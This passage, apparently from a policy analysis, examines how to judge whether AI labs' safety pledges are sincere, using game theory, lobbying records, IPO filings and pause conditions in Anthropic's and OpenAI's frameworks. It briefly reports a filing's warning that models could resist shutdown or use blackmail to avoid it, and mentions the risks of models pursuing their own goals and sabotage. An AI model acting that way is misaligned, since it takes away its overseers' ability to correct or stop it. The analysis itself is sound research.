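Bauer also explains that such promises can fail because nobody can prove a violation, and penalties on AI labs would have the same weakness. In the example, if outsiders could prove only 20% of violations, the insincere lab's expected penalty would drop to $40m, and it would sign to gain $60m in goodwill. The agreement deters it only if the chance of proof is above 30%. Bauer shows that AI can make this worse, because a reviewer who relies on the same underlying model as the provider tends to miss the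 same errors.

The penalty must also be both large enough and collectable. To compensate a victim fully on average, it has to equal the harm divided by the chance of proving the failure, so a 50% chance of proof calls for a penalty of twice the harm. Courts may refuse to enforce such a penalty, because American contract law, in Bauer's estimate, allows little more than the actual loss. The company must also be able to pay. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz, which would cover very large fines but not the catastrophes that AI labs themselves warn about. A $500m penalty, however, is less than half a percent of that sum, and a lab might accept it as the cost of breaking its word.

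Patell and Guest also raise the problem that intentions change. A government's leaders may be replaced, or may want different things once they have more power. The same can happen at a lab that goes public or takes the lead over its rivals. A sacrifice the lab made in 2026 is evidence about the people who ran it then. A penalty still binds their successors, but only if it outweighs whatever they stand to gain by then.

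## Comparing what a lab tells different audiences

Labs face no penalty for most of what they say. A chief executive can warn the public of catastrophe, promise investors rapid growth and tell lawmakers that a safety bill goes too far in the same week, and nobody can fine the company if these statements conflict. But evaluators can compare them. If a lab tells voters that it wants binding rules while asking lawmakers to reject them, at least one of those statements is a poor guide to what it will do. Such contradictions are evidence of insincerity because a lab that describes its real plans would give every audience the same account.

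Once labs expect the comparison, they can have a communications team approve every speech and blog post. This removes contradictions from the public statements that trackers compare, so agreement between those statements shows mainly that the team is competent. A lab that wants different things from different people can still pursue them in other ways. It can let a trade association oppose a bill, or avoid taking a position. Its executives can fund candidates who will vote against the bill, and its staff can give assurances in conversation. The comparison may also make an honest lab whose staff speak freely look worse than a calculating one.

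### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody can verify it, and it does not bind the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener but wants a slightly different outcome. It shows that the speaker will in effect report only a range that contains the truth, and that talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

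Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. It wants the regulator to act as if the danger were 10 points lower than it is. The regulator cannot trust exact numbers, because a lab with a model at 50 would report 40. But the lab can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. A regulator who hears "below" will act as if the danger were 35, the average of that range, and one who hears "above" will act as if it were 85. A lab at exactly 70 would like the regulator to assume 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so either report suits it equally well. Every other lab does better by reporting truthfully.

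If the lab wanted the regulator to underestimate the danger by 25 points or more, no such dividing line would exist, and the regulator would learn nothing. A vague statement about risk may therefore be the most that a lab with some commercial interest in the answer can credibly say, rather than an evasion.

### Speaking to two audiences at once

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, added a second listener. Suppose a lab plans either to be cautious, delaying models that do badly in safety tests, or to be fast. It wants recruits to think it is cautious and investors to think it is fast. The table shows how much the lab benefits, in arbitrary units, if each group believes what the lab wants it to.

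| Lab's real plan | Recruits believe it is cautious | Investors believe it is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 3 |
| Fast | 2 | 6 |

If the lab speaks to each group separately, it will tell recruits that it is cautious and investors that it is fast, whatever its plan, so neither group learns anything. If it has to make one statement to both, a cautious lab gets 5 for saying "cautious" and 3 for saying "fast", while a fast lab gets 6 for saying "fast" and 2 for saying "cautious", so both kinds of lab tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, where both audiences can trust a public statement even though neither could trust a private one.

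Public statements don't always have this effect. If a fast lab valued the recruits' belief at 7 instead of 2, it would call itself cautious in public, and nobody could learn anything from that statement. An extra audience can even make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less candid if the person it describes will read it. So when a lab's public and private statements differ, an evaluator can't assume that the private one is false.

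The discipline also breaks down if the lab can talk to one audience privately. Suppose the fast lab says "cautious" in public but privately shows investors a budget that proves otherwise. It gets 2 from recruits and 6 from investors, for a total of 8, compared with 6 if it had been honest. If someone exposes the difference, assume the lab loses the 2 from recruits and another 4 through damage to its reputation, leaving it with 2. On average, the lab then does better with the double message than with honesty as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. A tracker who compares channels that nobody compared before can raise that chance enough to make honesty the better choice.

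Saying nothing can work as well as telling each audience something different. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a boss has two candidates for one promotion and wants both to stay at the firm. A candidate who learns that the other will get it leaves, but both may stay in the hope of promotion if the boss reveals nothing. A lab that takes no position on a safety bill can similarly keep the goodwill of investors who dislike the bill and of employees who want it.

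People seem to adjust what they say in this way. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding a second audience changed what senders communicated. As the theory predicts, senders also conveyed more information in games where they had a reason to be honest.

### Building the comparison

An evaluator should begin with one issue, worded narrowly enough that two statements about it can conflict. "Should the law require outside testing of the most capable models before release?" is narrow enough, but "AI safety" is too broad because a lab can support it in front of every audience without contradicting itself.

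The evaluator then records each statement in its own row of a table, with the speaker, the audience, the date, the exact claim and the penalty if the claim is false. The date matters because two statements made three years apart may reflect a change of mind. When two statements conflict, the evaluator can put more trust in the one with the heavier penalty. Lying to Congress about a fact is a crime, and investors can sue over material falsehoods in a share-offering document, but a lab that publishes a false blog post risks little more than embarrassment. A private assurance carries even less risk because the lab can deny having given it. These penalties apply mostly to claims of fact, so saying "we support sensible regulation" under oath is little riskier than saying it at a conference.

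The evaluator then compares what the lab has asked lawmakers to do with what it has told the public. A request to delete a testing requirement is better evidence of what a lab wants than a speech in favour of testing, because lawmakers might grant the request. The table should also include requests from trade associations and political groups, in separate rows that record how closely the lab is tied to each. It should also list relevant bills on which the lab was silent. If a lab commented on three similar bills but not a fourth, the evaluator should ask it why.

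### OpenAI on mandatory rules

The table below applies this to OpenAI's position on mandatory rules for the most capable ("frontier") models. It draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026.

| Date | Audience | Statement or act | Penalty for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US Senate | Sam Altman urges federal licensing and outside audits | Criminal, for a deliberate lie about a fact |
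| 2023 (reported) | EU officials | OpenAI asks that models such as GPT-4 avoid strict duties unless someone adapts them for specific uses | Little |
| 2024 | California lawmakers | OpenAI opposes SB 1047, including its outside evaluations and incident reporting | Little |
| 2025 | Congress | Altman says that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for US leadership in AI | Criminal, for a deliberate lie about a fact |
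| 2025 | California's governor | OpenAI asks the state to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own | Little |
| 2026 | Illinois lawmakers and the public | OpenAI endorses SB 315, which requires independent audits | Little |

The institute's source for the request to EU officials is a 2023 report in TIME. Taken with Altman's testimony that year, the request seems to show OpenAI asking for rules in public and resisting them in private, unless Altman wanted licences only for models more powerful than GPT-4. An evaluator could check whether the testimony contained such a limit, and whether OpenAI's proposal to the EU would have left more powerful models under strict duties. The limit would not explain the difference if OpenAI wanted the EU to exempt general-purpose models however capable they became.

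Altman's two appearances before Congress are harder to reconcile. He was addressing the same audience both times, so he had changed his position rather than tailored his message to different listeners. The institute notes that his public statements about risk also became more optimistic over those years, which suggests that he may have changed his mind. But the new position also suited OpenAI, which under licensing would have had to wait for approval before each release. An explanation from Altman of what had changed would support the view that he changed his mind, particularly if he gave it before a specific licensing proposal threatened OpenAI.

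OpenAI objected that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. This objection is consistent with wanting strong federal rules, so evaluators should check whether OpenAI pressed Congress for outside evaluations while opposing them in California. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill is a real move towards regulation, but it is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024. By the time of the endorsement, California and New York had passed their own safety laws, so a third state's law would have added less to OpenAI's burden.

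Political spending can make a lab's position harder to judge. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future, a network of political committees. It has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 and, by May 2026, had spent almost $16 million on candidates from both parties who support a national framework for AI. The institute reports that the group opposes "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and liability requirements. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any such group.

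Lehane's answer is relevant because executives are entitled to their own politics, but it leaves open whether OpenAI agrees with the group. If a senior figure at a lab funds opposition to testing requirements that the lab says it supports, the lab can publicly disagree with that opposition. If it declines to, an evaluator should give less weight to its stated support for testing.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

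The same index allows a rougher comparison of four labs on three state bills and on *preemption*, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed | Supported |
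| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Wanted federal leadership |
| Meta | Lobbied against | No public stance | Trade group opposed | Supported |

Anthropic's requests match its public warnings more closely than the other three labs' requests match theirs. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. This is evidence that Anthropic wants such rules, but it is weak evidence of why. A company that already publishes most of what a law requires could also want the law because complying would cost it less than it would cost its competitors.

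Sources disagree about Anthropic's record on SB 1047. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed the bill and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic raised early concerns about key provisions and worked on the final text, and that Dario Amodei then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Adding dates to a table of these positions resolves most of the disagreement, since Anthropic objected to an early version and became more supportive of a later one. This sequence is useful to an evaluator because, if lawmakers remove what a lab says it objects to, a lab that wanted a better bill should become more supportive, while one that wanted no bill will usually find another objection.

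When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also said that the federal government was the best place to deal with frontier safety. The institute treats this as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state action, but a company can prefer a federal law and still not want Congress to cancel the states' laws before passing a federal one.

Google's leaders talk about AI risk differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google opposed SB 1047, and trade groups that represent it opposed both later bills. Hassabis may well be sincere, but he does not control Google's lobbying. Anyone trying to predict what Google will ask of lawmakers should pay more attention to Pichai and the trade groups.

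A trade group's position is weaker evidence of a company's views than the company's own letter, because a member may not agree with everything the group does. Google and Meta both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the Illinois bill. An evaluator can ask each company whether it supported that position, tried to change it, or submitted a different view of its own. If a company says it favours safety rules but answers none of these questions, it benefits from the association's opposition without having to defend it.

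Meta does better on this comparison than its safety record might suggest. Mark Zuckerberg has described some extreme risks as theoretical and longer-term, and Meta has lobbied against strict rules in Brussels, Sacramento and New York. An outsider who listened to Zuckerberg would have predicted that lobbying fairly well. This consistency counts in Meta's favour under the definition of sincerity used here, though it does not make the lab safer. It may not last. Meta has said more about catastrophic risks since a leadership reshuffle in 2025, so its next response to a safety bill will be more informative than its earlier ones.

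### The charge that rhetoric outpaces conduct

The institute concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Its reviewers saw the clearest gap at Google DeepMind, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy" despite Hassabis's public statements. They described xAI as mostly silent on policy apart from Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047. They faulted OpenAI for its opposition to SB 53, its reversal on Illinois legislation within a month, and its connection to Leading the Future.

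The evidence is uneven. The reviewers say that OpenAI opposed SB 53, but the company-by-company record in the same index lists "no public stance" on that bill, alongside the letter asking California to align with federal and global rules. The letter may amount to opposition, but an evaluator should quote it and let readers judge. On the Illinois bill, the record lists only OpenAI's endorsement and doesn't explain the reversal. The charge against Google has better support, since Google itself opposed SB 1047 and its trade groups opposed two later bills.

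The institute campaigns for stronger regulation, and labs that advocate for it score higher on its panel's grading scale. But a lab can care about safety and still think a particular bill is badly written. A lab that opposes a bill contradicts its public statements only if the bill would do something the lab has said it wants, and the lab neither proposes a better way to do it nor supports an amended version.

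Anthropic escapes this charge but faces a related one. The institute notes that the company's warnings have become sharper while its unilateral safety commitments have become weaker. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, and about a month after his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, the company gave up its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic can again argue that pausing alone would put it behind without reducing the danger, but that argument would fail if Amodei had told the public that such commitments were necessary whatever competitors did.

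### Share-offering documents

Anthropic filed a public share-offering document in October 2026, which gives evaluators a long statement to investors, who can sue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company tells investors its models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it, and that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". So Anthropic does not hide from investors the risks it describes to the public.

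Warning investors about catastrophe is weaker evidence of a lab's sincerity than it seems, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk but will rarely have a case against one that lists too many. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Any competent lawyer would advise an AI company to mention catastrophe, whether or not its executives worry about it.

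Evaluators can learn more from how prominent and specific a warning is. Mowshowitz writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. A tracker could compare those passages with Amodei's 25% and ask whether an investor who read only the filing would arrive at a similar estimate. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues for a second prospectus to cover them. Securities law does not require one, so evaluators can't infer anything about Anthropic's sincerity from its absence, but a public one with penalties similar to the filing's would give them much more to compare.

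The most useful passages are those where a company tells investors something unwelcome and goes further than the law requires. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning that Anthropic's safety views may bring it "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had to disclose that risk but did not have to keep taking it, and TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the company has backed political groups and expects to continue. Anthropic is telling investors the same thing it tells the public, even though this makes it somewhat less appealing to them.

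Anthropic's statements about the speed of AI development leave very different impressions. In June 2026, the company publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. In the filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, the company presents AI that improves AI as its core business plan and says it will lose to rivals if it does not develop such AI. It also says it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The June endorsement also depended on other companies, so the two statements are consistent, but an evaluator who quoted only one would mislead readers.

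Securities law also gives a company preparing to sell shares reasons to say little about its prospects, so evaluators should not read much into an executive's sudden reticence at such a time. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing in June, for example, it kept to what the rule for such notices allows, saying only that an offering might happen and that it had not set the price or the number of shares. Labs that have no public offering document may have other filings. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, already publish annual reports with risk sections.

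### Private assurances about Anthropic's scaling policy

Statements that staff make in conversation are the hardest to obtain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has led to a dispute over such statements. The text always allowed the company to revise the policy. But after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one critic said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast.

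He had been asking the employees about a different, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which he believed Anthropic had broken. He says they disputed this and told him to hold the company to the scaling policy instead, because that was an explicit commitment. Another critic said people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers. Others complained that Anthropic's defenders had dismissed anyone who pointed to the revision clause.

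Karnofsky, one of the policy's designers, accepts part of this. He wrote that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if other labs did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he had always thought of the policy as a first version that might change fundamentally. His earlier writing on such commitments had also discussed escape clauses, which would let a company stop complying if someone who had made no such commitment was close to building more capable models. He thought the complaints probably had some truth to them, but he could not recall hearing such assurances himself, and he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom.

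Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large interest in the outcome. Even so, the critic who reported the dozen conversations said that Karnofsky's comments to him had been clear and consistent, and that his complaint was about the other employees. The two accounts are compatible, since the policy's designer may have seen it as a draft while his colleagues sincerely described it as a firm commitment, perhaps because they wanted it to be one.

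An outsider who relied on the revision clause would have made the better prediction. A company loses some trust when it publicly rewrites a commitment, so some critics go a little too far when they argue that a commitment it can rewrite at any time is no commitment at all. Still, their argument is a good reason to give a promise no more weight than its revision clause allows.

To get specifics on record, someone who receives a private assurance can write it down the same day and email it back, asking whether it is accurate and whether they may quote it as the company's position. If the company agrees, the assurance becomes a public statement that a tracker can compare with others. If the company declines, the recipient knows not to rely on the assurance. Some employees will decline only because they aren't authorized to speak for the company, in which case the question should go to someone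 who is.

### Tailoring, disagreement and changes of mind

Two statements that seem to conflict may be *honest tailoring*, where a lab only chooses what to emphasise for each audience. To check, an evaluator can imagine the lab giving each statement to the other audience. A lab that tells engineers about test methods and investors about legal liability could swap the two statements without retracting anything, even if neither audience would be interested. If a lab would have to retract something, it was doing more than choosing what to emphasise.

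If a lab's statements differ because its executives disagree, each executive will say much the same thing to every audience, as Hassabis and Pichai appear to. Nobody needs to be lying, but the lab should not get credit for its most worried executive's views unless they prevail when a decision is at stake. A lab can also exploit the disagreement by sending the worried executive to safety conferences and the cheerful one to meet investors. An evaluator can look for this by checking whether the lab matches speakers to audiences' preferences more closely than the speakers' jobs would explain.

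If a lab has really changed its view, its statements will differ by date. The lab should give the new position to every audience at about the same time, say that it has changed, and explain why. It should also keep to the new view when that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic announced its retreat from the promise to pause and gave its reasons publicly. A change of view can therefore explain why its policies differ before and after February 2026, but not why employees reportedly described the old policy differently from what its text allowed, since those descriptions and the text existed at the same time.

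## Checking whether an announced condition can ever apply

Evaluators also give labs credit for an *announced condition*, a public statement of what would make the lab stop, slow down or change course. But a lab can get the same credit for a condition that will never require anything of it.

Suppose that announcing a pause condition earns a lab goodwill worth $60m, and that a pause would cost it $1bn. If the condition has a 17% chance of ever applying, the expected cost is $170m, so an insincere lab would do better to say nothing. If the chance is only 3%, the expected cost is $30m, so the lab would gain by making the announcement. Each requirement added to the condition makes a pause less likely, but the headline will still be that the lab is willing to pause.

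### The parts of a condition

An evaluator can split a condition into eight parts and look for a weakness in each. One part is the *competitor clause*, which makes a lab's promise depend on what rival labs do.

| Part | What it settles | How it can leave the condition empty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen | Nobody could recognise the event, or it would come too late |
| Measure | What evidence shows that it has happened | The lab picks the test afterwards |
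| Judge | Who decides | The lab's own executives decide |
| Required action | What the lab must then do | The lab only has to "consider" acting |
| Deadline | How soon it must act | The lab can release the model first |
| Terms for ending it | When the lab may resume | The lab may resume whenever it feels ready |
| Competitor clause | How rivals' conduct changes the promise | One careless rival cancels it |
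| Right to amend | Who can change the text, and when | The lab can change it as the trigger approaches |

Most of these weaknesses can have an innocent cause. For example, executives may decide whether the condition has been met because nobody outside the lab has the access to do so. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much the weaknesses matter together, and two checks help with that.

### Would a critic and a supporter agree?

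The first check is whether a critic and a supporter of the lab would agree on when the condition applies. To test this, an evaluator can write twenty short scenarios, some clear and some borderline, and ask a critic and a supporter to judge them independently, using only the condition's text. If they agree on 18, the wording is good, but agreement on 11 is little better than the 10 expected from random guessing.

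It is best to do this early, before either person knows which answer will help their side. The dispute over OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, began only after the company released the model.

A condition can pass this check and still be worthless. If a lab promised to pause on the day every other AI company paused, the critic and the supporter would agree every day that the lab was free to carry on.

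### How likely is the condition to apply?

The second check is to estimate the chance that all the requirements will hold at once. Suppose there are five, each 70% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Readers tend to think the whole condition is likely because each requirement sounds likely. For the whole condition to be 50% likely, each requirement would have to be about 87% likely.

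Requirements are rarely independent. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be cooperative, in which case each requirement is 90% likely, or hostile, in which case each is 50% likely. Each is still 70% likely overall, but the chance that all five hold is now half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.5⁵, or about 31%.

| How the five requirements are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| Some rule out others | As low as 0% |
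| Independent | 17% |
| All depend on the political climate, as above | 31% |
| All hold together or all fail together | 70% |

Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. Once four labs have stopped, the fifth has more to gain by continuing, so it could be less likely to agree if the first four do.

An evaluator can estimate the chance that the first requirement is met, then the chance that the second is met if the first is, and so on, and multiply the results. The product can't exceed the chance of the least likely requirement. For example, if the condition requires an agreement between the United States and China, and that agreement has a 10% chance, the condition has at most a 10% chance of being met.

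A good condition may be unlikely to apply simply because the danger is unlikely, so a low probability does not by itself count against a lab. The evaluator should also ask how likely the lab would be to have to act if the danger did arise. If that is unlikely too, the condition is a poor safeguard.

### The calls for a conditional pause in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, warned that AI systems might come to design their own successors. Scientific American quoted the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The trigger, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, was AI improving itself faster than society could manage the consequences. Critics and supporters could argue for years about whether society was managing them, and therefore about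 whether the condition had been met.

Anthropic also wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for verifying that others had stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down or paused too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage critically. "We expect that we would" is a forecast, so if Anthropic later carried on, it could say that its forecast had been wrong.

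CFR, an American think tank, quotes the essay's account of what a meaningful pause would need. Together with the pledge, this gives about five requirements:

1. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier agree to stop.
2. The agreement covers labs in more than one country.
3. The labs accept the same conditions for stopping.
4. Each lab has a way to verify what the others are doing.
5. The others do in fact stop.

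Giving each of these requirements a 70% chance produces the 17% in the example, but 70% looks too high. Daily Sabah reported that observers widely regarded Anthropic's condition as nearly impossible to fulfil soon. The requirements are also closely related, since an agreement between governments would probably meet several of them at once. An evaluator therefore mainly needs to estimate the chance of such an agreement.

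In Anthropic's favour, any coordinated pause would need requirements like these, so the company did not invent them to make its promise safe. CFR notes that Anthropic acknowledged four great challenges to its own proposal. Anthropic also said that the Anthropic Institute, its research arm, would help build the verification systems. A lab that wants its condition to apply will work on the requirement least likely to be met, so outsiders can check Anthropic's progress now by asking what the institute has spent on verification, what it has published and which rivals have tried its methods.

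A few days later, OpenAI suggested a multilateral body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". OpenAI specified what kind of body would decide but not what would trigger a slowdown, and it described a power for that body to use rather than a step OpenAI would take itself. In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the forum would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage, which at least gives countries and companies a reason to comply. Daily Sabah points out that since 2023 OpenAI has wanted an international authority able to limit the "rate of growth in AI capability". Only governments can create one, but after three years, anyone tracking these proposals can fairly ask what OpenAI has done to persuade them.

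Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described a judge more fully than the other two have. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records that he replied "I think so" when an interviewer at Davos in January asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. In July, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". Fortune (2026) compares the plan to FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. The labs would pay for the new body, its board would include independent experts, and it would develop the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier.

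The words "if deemed necessary" are as vague as OpenAI's "if necessary", but Hassabis's plan includes a process for making them specific, with a target start date. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year, with voluntary participation at first. The plan's main weaknesses are that the labs would fund the body that judges them and that a voluntary member could leave before a slowdown. It is also only a proposal and does not oblige Google to do anything.

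These calls have some support inside the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need. The statement takes little effort to sign and commits no employer, but it suggests that many insiders see the lack of these tools as a real obstacle and want it removed.

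### The pause terms in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework used to contain a simpler promise. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

Even that promise had a competitor clause. Williams and Freund trace how it grew in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to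 pause.

Williams and Freund explain that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. In that case, the old text required Anthropic to keep its strong safeguards, but the new text lets it stay with the weaker ones.

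The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, effective July 8. It requires a delay in two scenarios, and the changelog lists no revision to either since version 3.0.

| Part | Anthropic is in the lead | Rivals have strong safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
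| Required action | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall risk reduction |
| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Ends early if | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | No separate term |

A critic and a supporter would struggle to agree on what counts as "clear evidence", "soon", a "strong argument" or a "significant lead". The lead scenario is also easier to end than to trigger, because it begins only with clear evidence that no competitor is close but ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing its lead is significant.

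The larger problem is a gap between the two scenarios. Suppose Anthropic and one careless rival are both about to build a highly capable model. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the rival has no strong safety case. So neither would require a delay, though a close race against a reckless competitor is when many people would most want one. Clear evidence of a long lead would be hard to find with OpenAI and Anthropic each releasing models every month or so, as they were in June.

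In a third scenario, a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this, calling these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and saying that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this only describes its attitude, so a tracker could not later find that Anthropic had broken its word.

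Anthropic's own officers also judge whether a risk assessment is good enough. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. If they justify going ahead largely by comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other developers' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

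Both scenarios also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice since February. Models meet the definition if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is probably the cause. In version 3.0, acceleration meant compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 changed the threshold to twice the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, the rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed without such help.

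Suppose progress on a capability index once reached 10 points a year, and this year it would have slowed to 6 without AI tools but is 13 with them. Since 13 is more than double 6, this year passes the speed test in version 3.1. It fails in version 3.4, which also requires at least 20 points, double the earlier 10.

Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a take-off in progress, and that there is no strong reason to expect one if AI help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

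### OpenAI's competitor clause and its Charter

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a competitor clause that works in the opposite direction. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Anyone tracking the clause should confirm that it is still in force before relying on it.

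A clause that lets a lab loosen its safeguards if any rival lacks comparable ones is much more likely to apply than a promise to pause that depends on every rival behaving well. Suppose OpenAI has five rivals, and each is 70% likely to keep comparable safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is about 17%, so the chance that at least one does not is about 83%.

The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is the most useful part for evaluators. If a tracker finds that OpenAI has weakened a safeguard because of a rival and has not said so, OpenAI has broken its own rule. The other limits depend on OpenAI's judgement of overall risk, about which a critic and a supporter could easily disagree.

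In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

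The two-year figure makes this condition more precise than most. In June 2026, OpenAI predicted that AI able to build its own successors with little human help would arrive by March 2028, less than two years later. Such AI is not the same as AGI, and the prediction was not about a rival. But if OpenAI thinks rivals are progressing about as fast, the timing part of its trigger may be close to being met.

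The rest of the clause gives OpenAI several ways to avoid acting on it. OpenAI can say that it is ahead itself or that the leading rival is not value-aligned, and the clause names nobody else to decide. The clause also sets no deadline for the assistance to begin. A tracker could ask OpenAI which labs would qualify as value-aligned today and what evidence would show that one of them was ahead. OpenAI might decline to answer for an innocent reason, since lawyers would worry about competitors agreeing to stop competing. It could then explain how it expects to keep the promise within competition law.

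### The charge of moving the goalposts

Critics of version 3.0 say, in effect, that Anthropic changed its conditions as they came close to being met. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released such models first. He reports that some people now think lab commitments are worthless. Others had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause that made the policy worth having.

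The timing lends this charge some support. The older policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, according to its policy page, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

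But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the threshold did not require one. This makes it harder to argue that the company removed the threshold to avoid writing such reports.

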